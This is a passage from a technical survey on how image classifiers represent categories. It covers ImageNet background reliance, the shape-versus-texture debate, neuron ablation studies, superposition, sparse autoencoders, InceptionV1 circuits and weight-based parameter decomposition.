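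Testing in new places avoids that difficulty. Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes from a newer radar collection of 40 civilian vehicles. It got 96.8% right on other images from those scenes, but only 22.8% in three unfamiliar ones. A second network, trained with most of the background blanked out, got 30.8% right in the unfamiliar scenes, so the background had lowered the first network's accuracy there. But the second network had scored 94.7% in the familiar scenes, so the background explains only part of the failure. Gwern considers such problems real but thinks the legend exaggerates them. Here, both networks stayed well above the 2.5% expected from guessing, though they were too inaccurate to rely on.

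### Swapping the backgrounds in ImageNet

ImageNet's photographs come from many people, places and cameras, so a single accident of weather or film is unlikely to affect a whole category, but typical surroundings can. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad groups, such as dogs, insects and vehicles, then cut out the objects and pasted them onto other backgrounds. Because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges, they compared objects pasted onto a background from their own group with objects pasted onto a background from a random group. ResNet-50, trained on ordinary ImageNet, got 82.3% right with same-group backgrounds and 76.3% with random ones. Across the five ImageNet-trained networks they tested, accuracy was 6 to 14 percentage points lower with random backgrounds.

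These losses are much smaller than the ones in the legend. The same ResNet-50 scored 17.8% when given only backgrounds, not far above the 11% expected from guessing. Networks trained only on backgrounds scored 40 to 50%, so ImageNet's backgrounds contain more information about the labels than ResNet-50 normally uses. Carefully chosen backgrounds caused far more errors than random ones. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made a classifier give the background's label instead of the object's.

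They could also remove the dependence by training a network on objects placed on random backgrounds, which served the same purpose as the muddy truck. This network did 17.3 points better on such pictures than one trained on the originals. When shown only backgrounds, it did little better than guessing.

### Shape or texture?

A network could respond to the tank itself, but to its painted steel rather than its outline. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. ResNet-50, a convolutional neural network (CNN), labeled a cat with elephant skin "Indian elephant". Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 78% of ResNet-50's matched the texture, while 96% of people's matched the shape. The researchers then repainted ImageNet's pictures in the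 styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label. After training on these pictures, a network of the same design matched the shape 81% of the time.

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) disputes the preference for texture that many researchers had come to treat as a basic fact about such networks. It points out that the added textures contained pieces of shape and colour, and covered the background as well as the object. The human participants had also answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape.

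Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead, and measured how much of its normal accuracy a standard ResNet-50 kept:

| Change to the picture | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Texture smoothed | 80% | 98% |
| Cut into 9 squares and shuffled | 83% | 97% |
| Cut into 36 squares and shuffled | 28% | 76% |
| Colour removed | 92% | 100% |

Nine large squares destroy the outline but leave many parts whole, while 36 small ones break up the parts too. Burgert and colleagues conclude that the network depends mainly on local shape. A newer training recipe raised the 28% to 62%, so this dependence is not a fixed property of the network's design either. However, the comparison between texture and shape is uneven, because by their own measures the smoothing left about half of the texture, while the 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape.

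*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that people often could not identify the textures in the 2018 pictures. Participants scored 0.29 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. With clearer pictures, ResNet-50's preference for texture fell from 0.77 to 0.49, which is practically no preference. Kim and colleagues chose 20 groups of objects that are easy to recognise by one cue or the other, so the 0.49 figure may not hold for tanks.

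The general claim that ImageNet networks recognize objects by texture now looks doubtful. The evidence that scrambling parts impairs recognition far more in ResNet-50 than in people is stronger, because both saw the same pictures. For tanks, the dispute is partly about what "texture" and "shape" mean, since a run of track links is both a repeating pattern and a part with its own shape.

### What does the tank row respond to?

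The word "tank" at position 847 is the label people gave to the pictures that training used to raise that row's score. The network learned whatever separated those pictures from the rest, which could be tracks, gun barrels, mud or some mixture that has no name. To find out which, someone has to change the pictures and see how the score changes.

There is little published evidence about ImageNet's tank category. Xiao and colleagues put 42 kinds of vehicle into a single group. Henderson and Rothe, who had the legend in mind, tested VGG16, an older ImageNet network, on one photograph of Renault tanks from the First World War, covering different parts of the picture in turn. The network still classified the picture as "tank" when parts of the sky were covered, but its confidence fell sharply when parts of the treads were covered. They also calculated how sensitive the tank score was to each pixel,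 and the pixels that affected it most appeared to be on the tank.

So the network was not relying on the weather in that photograph. But one picture can't show how it treats tanks in general, and treads don't distinguish tanks from half-tracks. A proper test would include many tanks pasted onto roads, beaches and museum floors, and trucks and half-tracks pasted where tanks usually stand. It would also need tanks pasted onto other tanks' backgrounds, to measure how much pasting itself lowers the score, and new photographs from sources that ImageNet's makers did not use. If the score depended on the vehicle in all these pictures, covering the turret in some and the tracks in others would show which parts matter.

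## Does one neuron stand for a category, or many together?

If covering a tank's tracks lowers the tank score, ResNet-50 uses the tracks. But we still wouldn't know how the network represents them between the pixels and the score. Covering the tracks must change some activations, and the change could be in one neuron or in hundreds.

Researchers have proposed three answers. The simplest is that each concept has its own neuron, which is active when the concept appears in the image. Neuroscientists worked with a similar idea for about a century and found cells in the visual system that respond to edges or even to faces. The opposite view is that a concept is a pattern over many neurons, none of which means much alone, just as no single pixel in a photograph means "tank".

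The third answer is that a concept is a direction in a layer. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a direction as a fixed weighted sum of the layer's neurons, such as 0.6 times one activation plus 0.8 times another. The larger the sum, the more strongly the concept is present. A single neuron is also a direction, with a weight of 1 for itself and 0 for the others. A direction over many neurons is also a pattern, but a simple one, because the next layer can compute it with a single weighted sum.

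ResNet-50's tank row is a direction in this sense, so the network's design determines how the last step represents each of the thousand labels. The design doesn't determine how earlier layers represent tanks, or how any layer represents tracks or barrels, which have no row of their own.

### Matching neurons to labelled regions

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) treated every neuron as a possible concept detector. They combined several collections of pictures with labels for about 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, parts and objects. Most of the labels mark the exact pixels where the concept appears. They ran the pictures through a trained network and, for each neuron, found the level that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. They enlarged the neuron's grid of activations to the size of the picture, marked the region above that level, and compared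 it with the labelled region for each concept.

The score is the area the two regions share, divided by the total area they cover. If a neuron fires strongly on 1,000 pixels, trees cover 3,000, and 400 pixels are in both regions, the score for "tree" is 400 / 3,600, or 0.11. Each neuron gets the name of its highest-scoring concept and counts as a detector if that score is above 0.04.

That is a low bar, since two regions of equal size reach it when about 8% of each overlaps the other. Chance would produce much less overlap for most objects, so a match is some evidence of a link, but a "tree detector" may still fire mostly on other things. Bau and colleagues report that networks rank in the same order with other thresholds. They also asked people to judge the names for AlexNet, an older network. In its last filter layer, people accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of names that other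 people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82% respectively. The method also depends on its labels, so a neuron that responds consistently to something nobody has labelled will still score badly.

Single neurons match concepts better than random mixtures of neurons do, at least in one layer of AlexNet. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a 2013 study in which single neurons seemed no easier to interpret than random weighted sums of neurons. To test this, Bau and colleagues replaced the layer's 256 neurons with 256 random mixtures of them. They used a rotation, which loses no information and which the next layer could undo, so the network would classify exactly as well as before. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. One likely reason is that the network sets negative activations to zero separately for each neuron, so the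 layer doesn't treat all directions alike.

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied the method to a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and airfields. The 512 neurons in its last filter layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours, and several neurons sometimes matched the same concept. The training labels named only scenes, yet one neuron picked out airplanes. Its overlap score was only 0.09, but a simple threshold on its activation separated ImageNet's airliners and warplanes from other objects with 85.6% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A neuron with a low overlap score can therefore still be a useful detector. This one may have scored low because it fires on only part of each airplane.

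### Switching neurons off

A neuron might respond to snow without affecting the network's answer. Bau and colleagues tested for this by forcing neurons to output zero. The four neurons that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Neurons switched off, out of 512 | Ski resorts told from other scenes | All 365 scenes told apart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
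| The 4 most important for ski resorts | 64.0% | – |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The 492 least important for ski resorts | 77.7% | 2.1% |
| (Guessing) | 50% | 0.27% |

The network relied almost entirely on 20 neurons, about 4% of the layer, to recognize ski resorts, and it hardly needed them for other scenes. On average across all 365 scenes, switching off the 20 most important neurons for a scene left its accuracy at 53.0%, while switching off the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The researchers ranked the neurons on training pictures and tested the effect of switching them off on new pictures, so they weren't just picking neurons that happened to matter for the test.

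None of the 20 neurons is a ski-resort neuron. In general, neurons that mattered to many kinds of scene were easier to name than those that mattered to only one or none. Each category seems to be represented by a small group of neurons, some of them shared with other groups, rather than by a single neuron or a pattern over the whole layer.

Image generators allow a more direct test, because switching a neuron on or off changes the picture. In a network that generates churches, turning off the 20 neurons that best matched trees removed 53.3% of the tree pixels. The walls behind the missing trees appeared in their place. Nearly half the tree pixels survived, so other neurons must have contributed to them. When the researchers turned on 20 door neurons, doors appeared on buildings, especially where there had been a window, but almost never in the sky. Turning on the same neurons had different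 effects depending on the rest of the picture.

### Do neurons that favour one category matter more?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, studied preferences for whole categories rather than for things like snow. Their selectivity index compares a neuron's average activation on its favourite category with its average on all the others:

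selectivity = (favourite − others) / (favourite + others)

A channel that averages 3 on tanks and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 2/4, or 0.5. A score of 0 means no preference, and 1 means the neuron responds to only one category.

If classification depended mainly on selective neurons, switching them off should do the most damage. In a small network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was close to zero (0.095). In a network for CIFAR-10, it was −0.428, so switching off more selective neurons tended to do less damage. In a 50-layer residual network trained on ImageNet, switching off selective channels did no more damage than switching off others.

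In the same study, Morcos and colleagues shuffled some of the training labels, so that a network could only memorise them. As they switched off more neurons at random, this network lost accuracy faster than one trained on the correct labels. They suggest that memorising takes up more of a network's capacity than finding a pattern, so switching off neurons at random is more likely to remove ones that affect its accuracy.

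Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall accuracy is the wrong thing to measure. They switched off one bed-detecting neuron in an AlexNet trained on scenes. Overall accuracy fell from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23% and on bedrooms by 15%. A 23-point loss in one of 365 categories moves the average by only 0.06 points. For more than half the neurons in the same layer, switching off that neuron made at least one category lose over 10% of its accuracy. Selectivity predicted these losses in individual categories, though Zhou and colleagues confirmed that it was a poor guide to the overall loss.

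Both studies switch off neurons in a trained network, so they can miss the importance of what a neuron detects. If five neurons all detect beds, removing one may change nothing, even though bed detection is essential. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a study that removed neurons cumulatively and found selectivity mildly beneficial, although removing them one at a time had suggested otherwise. Switching off neurons also can't show whether the network needed to develop selective ones, since the other neurons learned to work alongside them.

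Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the training itself, adding a term to the loss that rewards or penalises the average selectivity of the neurons. In a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 with no effect on accuracy. When they cut it by a factor of about 20, accuracy fell by about 2%. On a reduced version of ImageNet, a moderate cut improved accuracy by over 2%. Increasing selectivity made every network worse. They also checked whether the networks had merely moved the selectivity from single neurons to other directions, and found that it had fallen there too.

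The answer also depends on the layer and on how far training has progressed. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed ResNet-50 as it learned ImageNet. Selectivity rose sharply in all four stages of the network during the first pass through the training images. It soon dropped again in the first three stages but stayed high in the last. Suppressing selectivity in the earlier stages from the start of training lowered the final accuracy, but suppressing it from the fifth pass onwards made little difference. Throughout training, switching off selective channels in the last stage did more harm than switching off random ones. Ranadive and colleagues think the selective neurons in the earlier stages of a trained network are left over from early training, though they don't know how such neurons help at that point.

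So a network can recognise categories well with hardly any neurons that favour one category. This doesn't conflict with the ski-resort results, because a snow detector responds to many kinds of scene and would get a low selectivity score. The evidence is against a "tank neuron" in the middle of the network, but it does little to show whether the network has a neuron for tracks.

### Three features in two neurons

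Some neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1, another ImageNet network, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When they generated pictures to activate the neuron as strongly as possible, the pictures contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, rather than some subtle quality that cats and cars share.

Network dissection would give such a neuron one name and hide its other responses. However, whether a neuron's responses count as unrelated depends partly on our vocabulary. Zhang, Lin and colleagues point out in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) that the set of pictures that activate a neuron is a concept of sorts, even if no language has a word for it. For the cat-and-car neuron, the generated pictures make it unlikely that the neuron is responding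 to a hidden quality that cats and cars share. *PURE* (2024) presents a way to split such neurons into purer features by tracing which circuits feed them. A circuit is a group of neurons, and the weights between them, that together compute something identifiable.

Networks may mix features because they have more features to represent than neurons. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) call this superposition and study it in very small networks. Each network compresses a list of features x into fewer neurons, h = Wx, then approximates x by computing Wᵀh + b and setting negative results to zero. W holds one direction for each feature, and b is a list of biases.

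Suppose there are three features (tracks, a teapot's spout and whiskers) and two neurons, with no biases. The network can give the features directions that point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

tracks = (1, 0), spout = (−0.5, 0.87), whiskers = (−0.5, −0.87)

To recover a feature, the network multiplies each of the two neurons' activations by the matching entry in the feature's direction, then adds the products. In this toy network, the activations can be negative.

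| In the picture | Two neurons | Sums for tracks, spout, whiskers | After zeroing negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Spout | (−0.5, 0.87) | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | 0, 1, 0 |
| Whiskers | (−0.5, −0.87) | −0.5, −0.5, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |
| Tracks and spout | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is present, the network recovers it perfectly, because the zeroing removes the incorrect negative sums for the other two. When tracks and a spout appear together, each comes out at half strength. When all three features appear, they cancel, and the layer's activations are the same as for an empty picture. The first neuron responds to all three features, and an activation of −0.5 there could mean a spout or whiskers. Nobody could interpret the layer one neuron at a time, although each feature has a clear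 direction.

The arrangement is worthwhile if the features are rare. If each appears independently in one picture in a hundred, two or more appear together in only about 3 pictures in 10,000. Giving each of the two neurons one feature and dropping the third would lose that feature in 1 picture in 100. If each feature appeared in half the pictures, two or more would appear together half the time, and the arrangement would be much less useful.

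Elhage and colleagues found that trained toy networks could represent more features than they had neurons when each feature was usually absent. With five features and two neurons, a network kept only the two most important features when all of them were common. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger layers can represent far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of neurons. The researchers warn that it is very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

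A neuron can respond to several features without superposition, though. If a network represents two features along directions rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features, but there are still no more features than neurons. The random mixtures in the AlexNet experiment were of this kind.

### Finding a direction from examples

If concepts are directions, one way to find them is to compute concept activation vectors. To find a direction for caterpillar tracks, researchers collect pictures with tracks and a set of random pictures, run both through the network, and record the activations at one layer. They then train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's weights are the concept activation vector. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, describe it as pointing away from random examples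 and towards examples of the concept.

The classifier shows whether the layer contains enough information to recognise tracks, but not whether the network uses that information. The method's second step tests this by moving the activations slightly along the vector and measuring whether the tank score goes up. Repeating this with random directions shows how large an effect to expect by chance.

The method can only test concepts that somebody has thought of and collected pictures for. Kowal and colleagues avoid this limit by grouping picture regions that produce similar activations in the network, then measuring how much each group at one layer contributes to groups at later layers. For the category "tow truck" in a VGG16 network, the last groups included tow trucks, but also roads, trees, people and the cars on tow. Both the tow trucks and their surroundings strongly affected the score. A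 list of concepts prepared in advance could easily have missed this dependence on surroundings, which is the same sort as the dependence on mud in the tank example.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, identify a problem with the second step. The direction that best detects a concept may differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations. Suppose tracks add (1, 0) to two neurons, while mud adds (1, 1). A picture with one unit of tracks and two of mud gives the activations (3, 2). Subtracting the second activation from the first gives 1, the amount of tracks. The direction for detecting tracks is therefore (1, −1), although tracks change the activations along (1, 0).

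Suppose someone tests the effect of tracks by moving the activations along the reading direction, from (3, 2) to (4, 1), which corresponds to three units of tracks and one of mud. This adds tracks and removes mud at the same time, so a change in the tank score can't be attributed to tracks alone. An earlier test of this kind used the reading direction. Doumanoglou and colleagues use the writing direction instead, and learn the two directions as a pair without needing labels. Their method recovered the right answers in artificial data where those were known. In real vision networks, it often found directions that were easier to interpret than those from older unsupervised methods.

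Their model assumes that everything else affecting the activations is independent of the concept. If the tanks in a collection usually stand in mud, that assumption fails, and the direction for tracks will also partly represent mud.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to search for many directions at once without specifying the concepts in advance. It is a second network that they train on the activations of the first. For each set of activations, it computes a long list of feature values, keeps the largest few and sets the rest to zero. It then multiplies each remaining value by that feature's direction and adds up the results. Training adjusts its weights to bring the total as close as possible to the original activations. In the triangle example, a perfect sparse autoencoder given the activations (−0.5, 0.87) would compute a value of 1 for one feature and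 0 for the other two.

The features are numbered directions, so someone still has to work out that one of them means "spout". In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) did this for 8,192 features at a time. They trained sparse autoencoders on the vision networks inside Gemma 3 and InternVL3, two systems that answer questions about pictures. The usual way to name a feature is to collect the pictures that activate it most and ask a language model what they have in common. Ferrando and colleagues instead gave the system a blank white picture, added one feature's direction to the activations at every position (called steering), and asked the system what it could see.

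The researchers checked each description by having an image generator draw pictures from it and measuring how often these activated the feature more than random photographs did. Guessing would give 50%. In the middle layer of Gemma 3's vision network, descriptions from steering scored 67.5%, and descriptions from the most strongly activating pictures, with the active regions highlighted, scored 79.1%. Combining the two methods gave 83.8%. Steering with random directions or the wrong features did substantially worse, so the descriptions depend on the feature.

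Steering alone was weaker on most measures, but it avoided the common mistake of describing a background as an animal. For one feature, the highlighted pictures produced the description "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering produced a description of thin branches with berries. Pictures of branches often contain birds. Among the 300 features on which the methods differed most, highlighted pictures led InternVL3 to make this mistake 125 times, while steering never did. These were the most favourable cases for steering, so the mistake is probably rarer among features in general.

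In a classifier, the equivalent test would be to add a direction for tracks to a picture's activations and check whether the tank score rises. A rise would show that the direction can affect the answer, but not that the network relies on it for ordinary photographs, where the feature may never be so strong and never appears on an otherwise blank background.

Even a well-trained sparse autoencoder may not represent each concept with a single feature. Zhang and colleagues show why for a common design in which each feature switches on at one side of a flat boundary. If the activations for other vehicles surround those for tanks, no single flat boundary can separate the tanks. Several features together might enclose them, but not if the activations for some other vehicles are mixed in with those for tanks.

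### Concepts that curve, and features that change between runs

A single direction suits a property that can be weak or strong, but not the angle from which a camera sees a tank. Views from 1 degree and 359 degrees are nearly identical, but they would lie at opposite ends of a line. A network could instead arrange the views in a circle, which takes at least two directions. A circle is an example of what mathematicians call a manifold, a term that also covers curved surfaces.

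Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, found such shapes in the language model Llama 3.1 8B, where the days of the week form a loop. Moving the activations along the loop from Wednesday to Thursday changed the model's answers smoothly, so the shape affects what the model does. A sparse autoencoder can represent a loop with a small group of features that work together along the whole loop, or with many features that each respond to a short stretch. The researchers found a mixture of the two, and individual features gave little sign of the loop.

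Their experiments used a language model and artificial data, so they are only indirect evidence about image classifiers. But something similar appears in InceptionV1, an image classifier. Olah and colleagues describe a family of its neurons that detect curved lines, each at its own orientation. As a picture rotates, one neuron's activation falls while the next one's rises, and together the neurons cover the full circle. Orientation is therefore represented by several neurons and more than one direction in activation space, though each neuron is easy to understand.

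Curved concepts may also explain two complaints about sparse autoencoders. Retraining one from different random weights can produce different features, which casts doubt on whether the features belong to the network. Bhalla and colleagues answer that there are many equally good ways to divide a loop into stretches, so two sets of features can describe the same loop. The other complaint is that steering with a single feature often works badly. If the feature covers only a short stretch of a curve, pushing the activations strongly along it moves them off the curve, to values that no real input would produce. Both explanations are plausible, but they make it harder to treat a single feature as a concept.

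The original networks also differ between training runs, and superposition can exaggerate the difference. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) considers two networks that have exactly the same features but mix them into their neurons in unrelated ways. When there are far more features than neurons, standard measures of similarity give the pair a score of roughly the number of neurons divided by the number of features. With 100 neurons and 1,000 features, the score would be only about 0.1 out of 1. In tests on DINO and CLIP, two widely used vision networks, sparse-autoencoder features matched better than the raw activations did, which supports the idea that different networks share features. However, the measures compare whole sets of features, so a good match doesn't require each feature in one network to have a counterpart in the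 other.

### From activations back to weights

A few neurons can account for most of a network's representation of a concept like snow. Many other concepts are better described as directions over several neurons, and some need a whole set of directions. No published experiment has settled which of these descriptions fits ImageNet's tank category. Even a perfect map of directions would describe the network's activations rather than its weights. For example, finding a direction for tracks after ResNet-50's third stage would show that information about tracks is present there while the network processes a picture of a tank.

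Millions of weights in the first three stages contribute to those activations, and the direction doesn't show which of them distinguish tracks from wheels, or whether the same weights also hold details of particular training photographs. A sparse autoencoder's weights don't show this either, because they belong to a separate network that learned to describe the activations, not to produce them. To find where the classifier's weights hold a concept, researchers have to follow the connections between neurons, as Olah and colleagues did for a car detector, or decompose the weights themselves.

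## Can a category be read from the weights themselves?

In a convolutional network, a small grid of weights connects each neuron to each neuron in the previous layer. Anyone who knows what both neurons respond to can work out from the grid how the network builds one feature from another. Olah and colleagues did this for a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cars.

### Wheels at the bottom, windows at the top

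The car neuron is in a layer called mixed4c, a little past the middle of the network. It draws on three neurons in the previous layer, which detect windows, wheels and car bodies. Each of the three connects to it through a grid of weights that covers a patch of the picture. Activity in the earlier neuron raises the car neuron's activation where the weight is positive and lowers it where the weight is negative. The weights are positive for windows at the top of the patch and for wheels at the bottom.

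As an invented example of how signs and positions can do this, suppose each grid has only two positions, top and bottom, and the car neuron has a bias of −1. The window weights are 1 at the top and −1 at the bottom, while the wheel weights are −1 at the top and 1 at the bottom. An upright car gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A window alone at the top or a wheel alone at the bottom gives 0. An overturned car gives −1 − 1 − 1 = −3, which the network changes to zero. If all four weights were 1, the overturned car would get the same activation as the upright one, and the neuron would respond to car parts in any arrangement.

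InceptionV1's curve detectors follow the same principle. Each has strong positive weights from simpler curve detectors with a similar orientation, and these weights are arranged along a curve. The weights from detectors with the opposite orientation are negative along that curve.

The next layer has no dedicated car neuron. The network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mainly respond to other things, especially dogs. Olah and colleagues explain this as superposition, which works here because photographs rarely show cars and dogs together. The network had a clean car signal one layer earlier, so it can separate cars from dogs, but mixing them makes the weights much harder to read. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the weight between them could reflect any of 25 pairs of meanings.

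### What the car circuit leaves open

Researchers could read the car circuit only because they had already named the neurons at both ends, based on their activations. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) describes the work in that order, first the neurons and then the weights. At the time, Olah's team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well.

The neurons' names may also be too specific. *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2016) found combinations of filters that detected wheels well but also responded to other things. If the "wheel" neuron behaves the same way, the circuit detects a broader pattern than a wheel below a window.

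Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) raise two further objections in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*. A drawing with three inputs leaves out every other connection to the car neuron, without a measurement of how much of the neuron's behaviour the three preserve. It also leaves the wheel and window neurons in the previous layer unexplained.

Hamblin and colleagues therefore automated the choice of connections. They picked a neuron, scored every grid of weights leading to it by its estimated effect on the neuron's activation, and set the lowest-scoring grids to zero without retraining. For one neuron in AlexNet's third layer, 13 of the 12,864 grids were enough to keep its activations highly correlated with the originals across 2,000 ImageNet pictures. Those 13 grids reach back to the pixels. Other neurons lost their normal behaviour much sooner as the researchers removed grids,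 so this example is not typical. *EXP-CAM* (2025) describes how Rajaram and colleagues later extracted circuits for recognising concepts from vision networks and changed the networks' predictions by editing those circuits.

The best evidence that people can read InceptionV1's weights comes from the curve detectors. Olah's team wrote a short program that filled in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers, using only their account of how the detectors work, and the result behaved much like the original. They also found curve detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a version of ResNet-50, though they call this evidence anecdotal. The car circuit has less support because it comes from one network. It also ends several layers before the output scores, so it doesn't show how the network scores any label.

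### Splitting the weights into parts

Reading the weights neuron by neuron no longer works well once "car" is spread over neurons that detect dogs. Parameter decomposition instead splits the weights into parts that add up to the original network, chosen so that any one input needs only a few of them. Removing the others should not change the output for that input.

The toy layer that squeezes tracks, a teapot's spout and whiskers into two neurons has six weights:

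| | Tracks | Spout | Whiskers |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neuron | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second neuron | 0 | 0.87 | −0.87 |

We could split this table into its two rows or its three columns, and either way the parts add up to the whole. But we need both rows and only one column to compute the activations for a picture of a spout. The tracks and whiskers columns multiply features that are absent from that picture, so we can delete them without changing the activations. Splitting by column therefore gives a simpler account of what the layer does, even though the first neuron takes part in all three columns.

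In this toy layer, each feature arrives as a separate number, so the right split is obvious. In a real network, the incoming activations are already mixtures, and a program has to search for the parts. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first method of this family, attribution-based parameter decomposition. The paper gives the example of a network that has learned that the sky is blue. The weights that store this fact might be spread across many neurons and several layers, but together they would form one part. Removing that part should affect the output only when the network uses the fact.

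The method starts with a set of candidate parts and trains them to add up to the original weights. For each input, it uses gradients to estimate how much each part affects the output. It then runs the network with only the highest-ranked parts and adjusts them to match the original network's output. A penalty also encourages each part to be simple. Braun and colleagues recovered the expected parts, with small errors, in three toy networks, one of which computed 100 simple functions with only 50 neurons.

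The method needs a lot of memory because every part is as large as the whole network. A thousand parts for ResNet-50 would take up about 98 gigabytes. The user must also choose in advance how many parts an input should use, and nobody knows that number for real networks.

### From toy networks to language models

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made the parts much smaller in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*. Each part belongs to a single layer and consists of two lists of numbers, a direction it reads from the incoming activations and a direction it writes to the outgoing ones. The spout part of the toy layer reads (0, 1, 0) and writes (−0.5, 0.87). A helper network estimates how necessary each part is for a given input, on a scale from 0 to 1. Training shrinks the less necessary parts by random amounts, which tests many combinations of removals instead of one, and requires the output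 to stay the same. A penalty pushes the helper network's estimates towards zero.

The stochastic method recovered the parts of the toy superposition networks almost exactly. In the network with 50 neurons, both it and the older attribution-based method found 100 parts in the weights leading into the neurons, one for each function. They disagreed about the weights leading out, where the attribution-based method found about 100 parts and the stochastic method found a single large one that every input uses. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the attribution-based result came from a badly chosen setting, so a decomposition that looked convincing was probably wrong even in a network built for the purpose.

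*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presented the first decomposition of a complete language model. It largely replaced random testing with an adversarial search for the combination of supposedly unneeded parts whose removal does the most damage. Training then reduces that damage. Testing different combinations matters because two parts can cancel each other out. If one always adds 5 to a score and another always subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the score.

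Their model has four layers and 67 million weights. The method split its 24 main weight matrices into 9,972 parts in active use, of which an average position in a text needed 205, or about 2%. Many of the parts have recognisable roles, such as responding to certain verbs. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model predicted text with different parts in place, and how much of the original training would have given the same result:

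| Parts in place | Loss (lower is better) | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unneeded parts shrunk at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only parts rated above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only parts rated above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

A model running only on its "needed" parts performs like one that stopped training very early, even though the losses are close, because small improvements late in training take a lot of computation. The decomposition also holds up poorly against a deliberate search for harmful removals. After 20 steps of searching, the divergence between the model's predictions and the original ones was 0.83, where 0 means identical, and after 320 steps it was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete resistance to such searches isn't desirable, because it would mean counting tiny contributions that matter only in extremely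 rare combinations. They still expect that better methods could resist much more than theirs does.

Another difficulty is that the parts depend on the random numbers the search starts from. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) report in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that two decompositions of this model matched only moderately. The best-matching directions had an average similarity of about 0.5, where 1 would mean they were the same.

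Vigouroux and Sharkey's own method needs less computation because it splits only the weights that matter for chosen data and leaves the rest as one large part. During training, it also runs ordinary text through the model, which stops the chosen parts from interfering with unrelated tasks. They applied it to the same four-layer model with CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, as the chosen data. It found 1,638 parts using about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model made only of these parts predicted CSS much as the original did, but did badly on English and other programming languages.

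Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, scaled up the approach by tying each part to a feature in the activations, similar to those a sparse autoencoder finds. Each part switches on when its feature is present, and together the parts must reproduce the output of the weight matrix they came from. This provides a direct training signal at that matrix, whereas the adversarial method depends partly on effects at the model's output.

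Cao and colleagues tested one matrix in each of three language models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B, with about 8 billion weights. For Gemma-2-2B, they asked a language model to find the odd one out among five examples, four on which one part was active and one from a different part. It succeeded 62% of the time with their parts and 20% of the time, the same as guessing, with parts from the adversarial method. Their parts are easier to interpret but meet a weaker standard for being the network's own, because the training objective doesn't require the parts to add up to the original weights, or the model to keep working when any combination of parts is removed.

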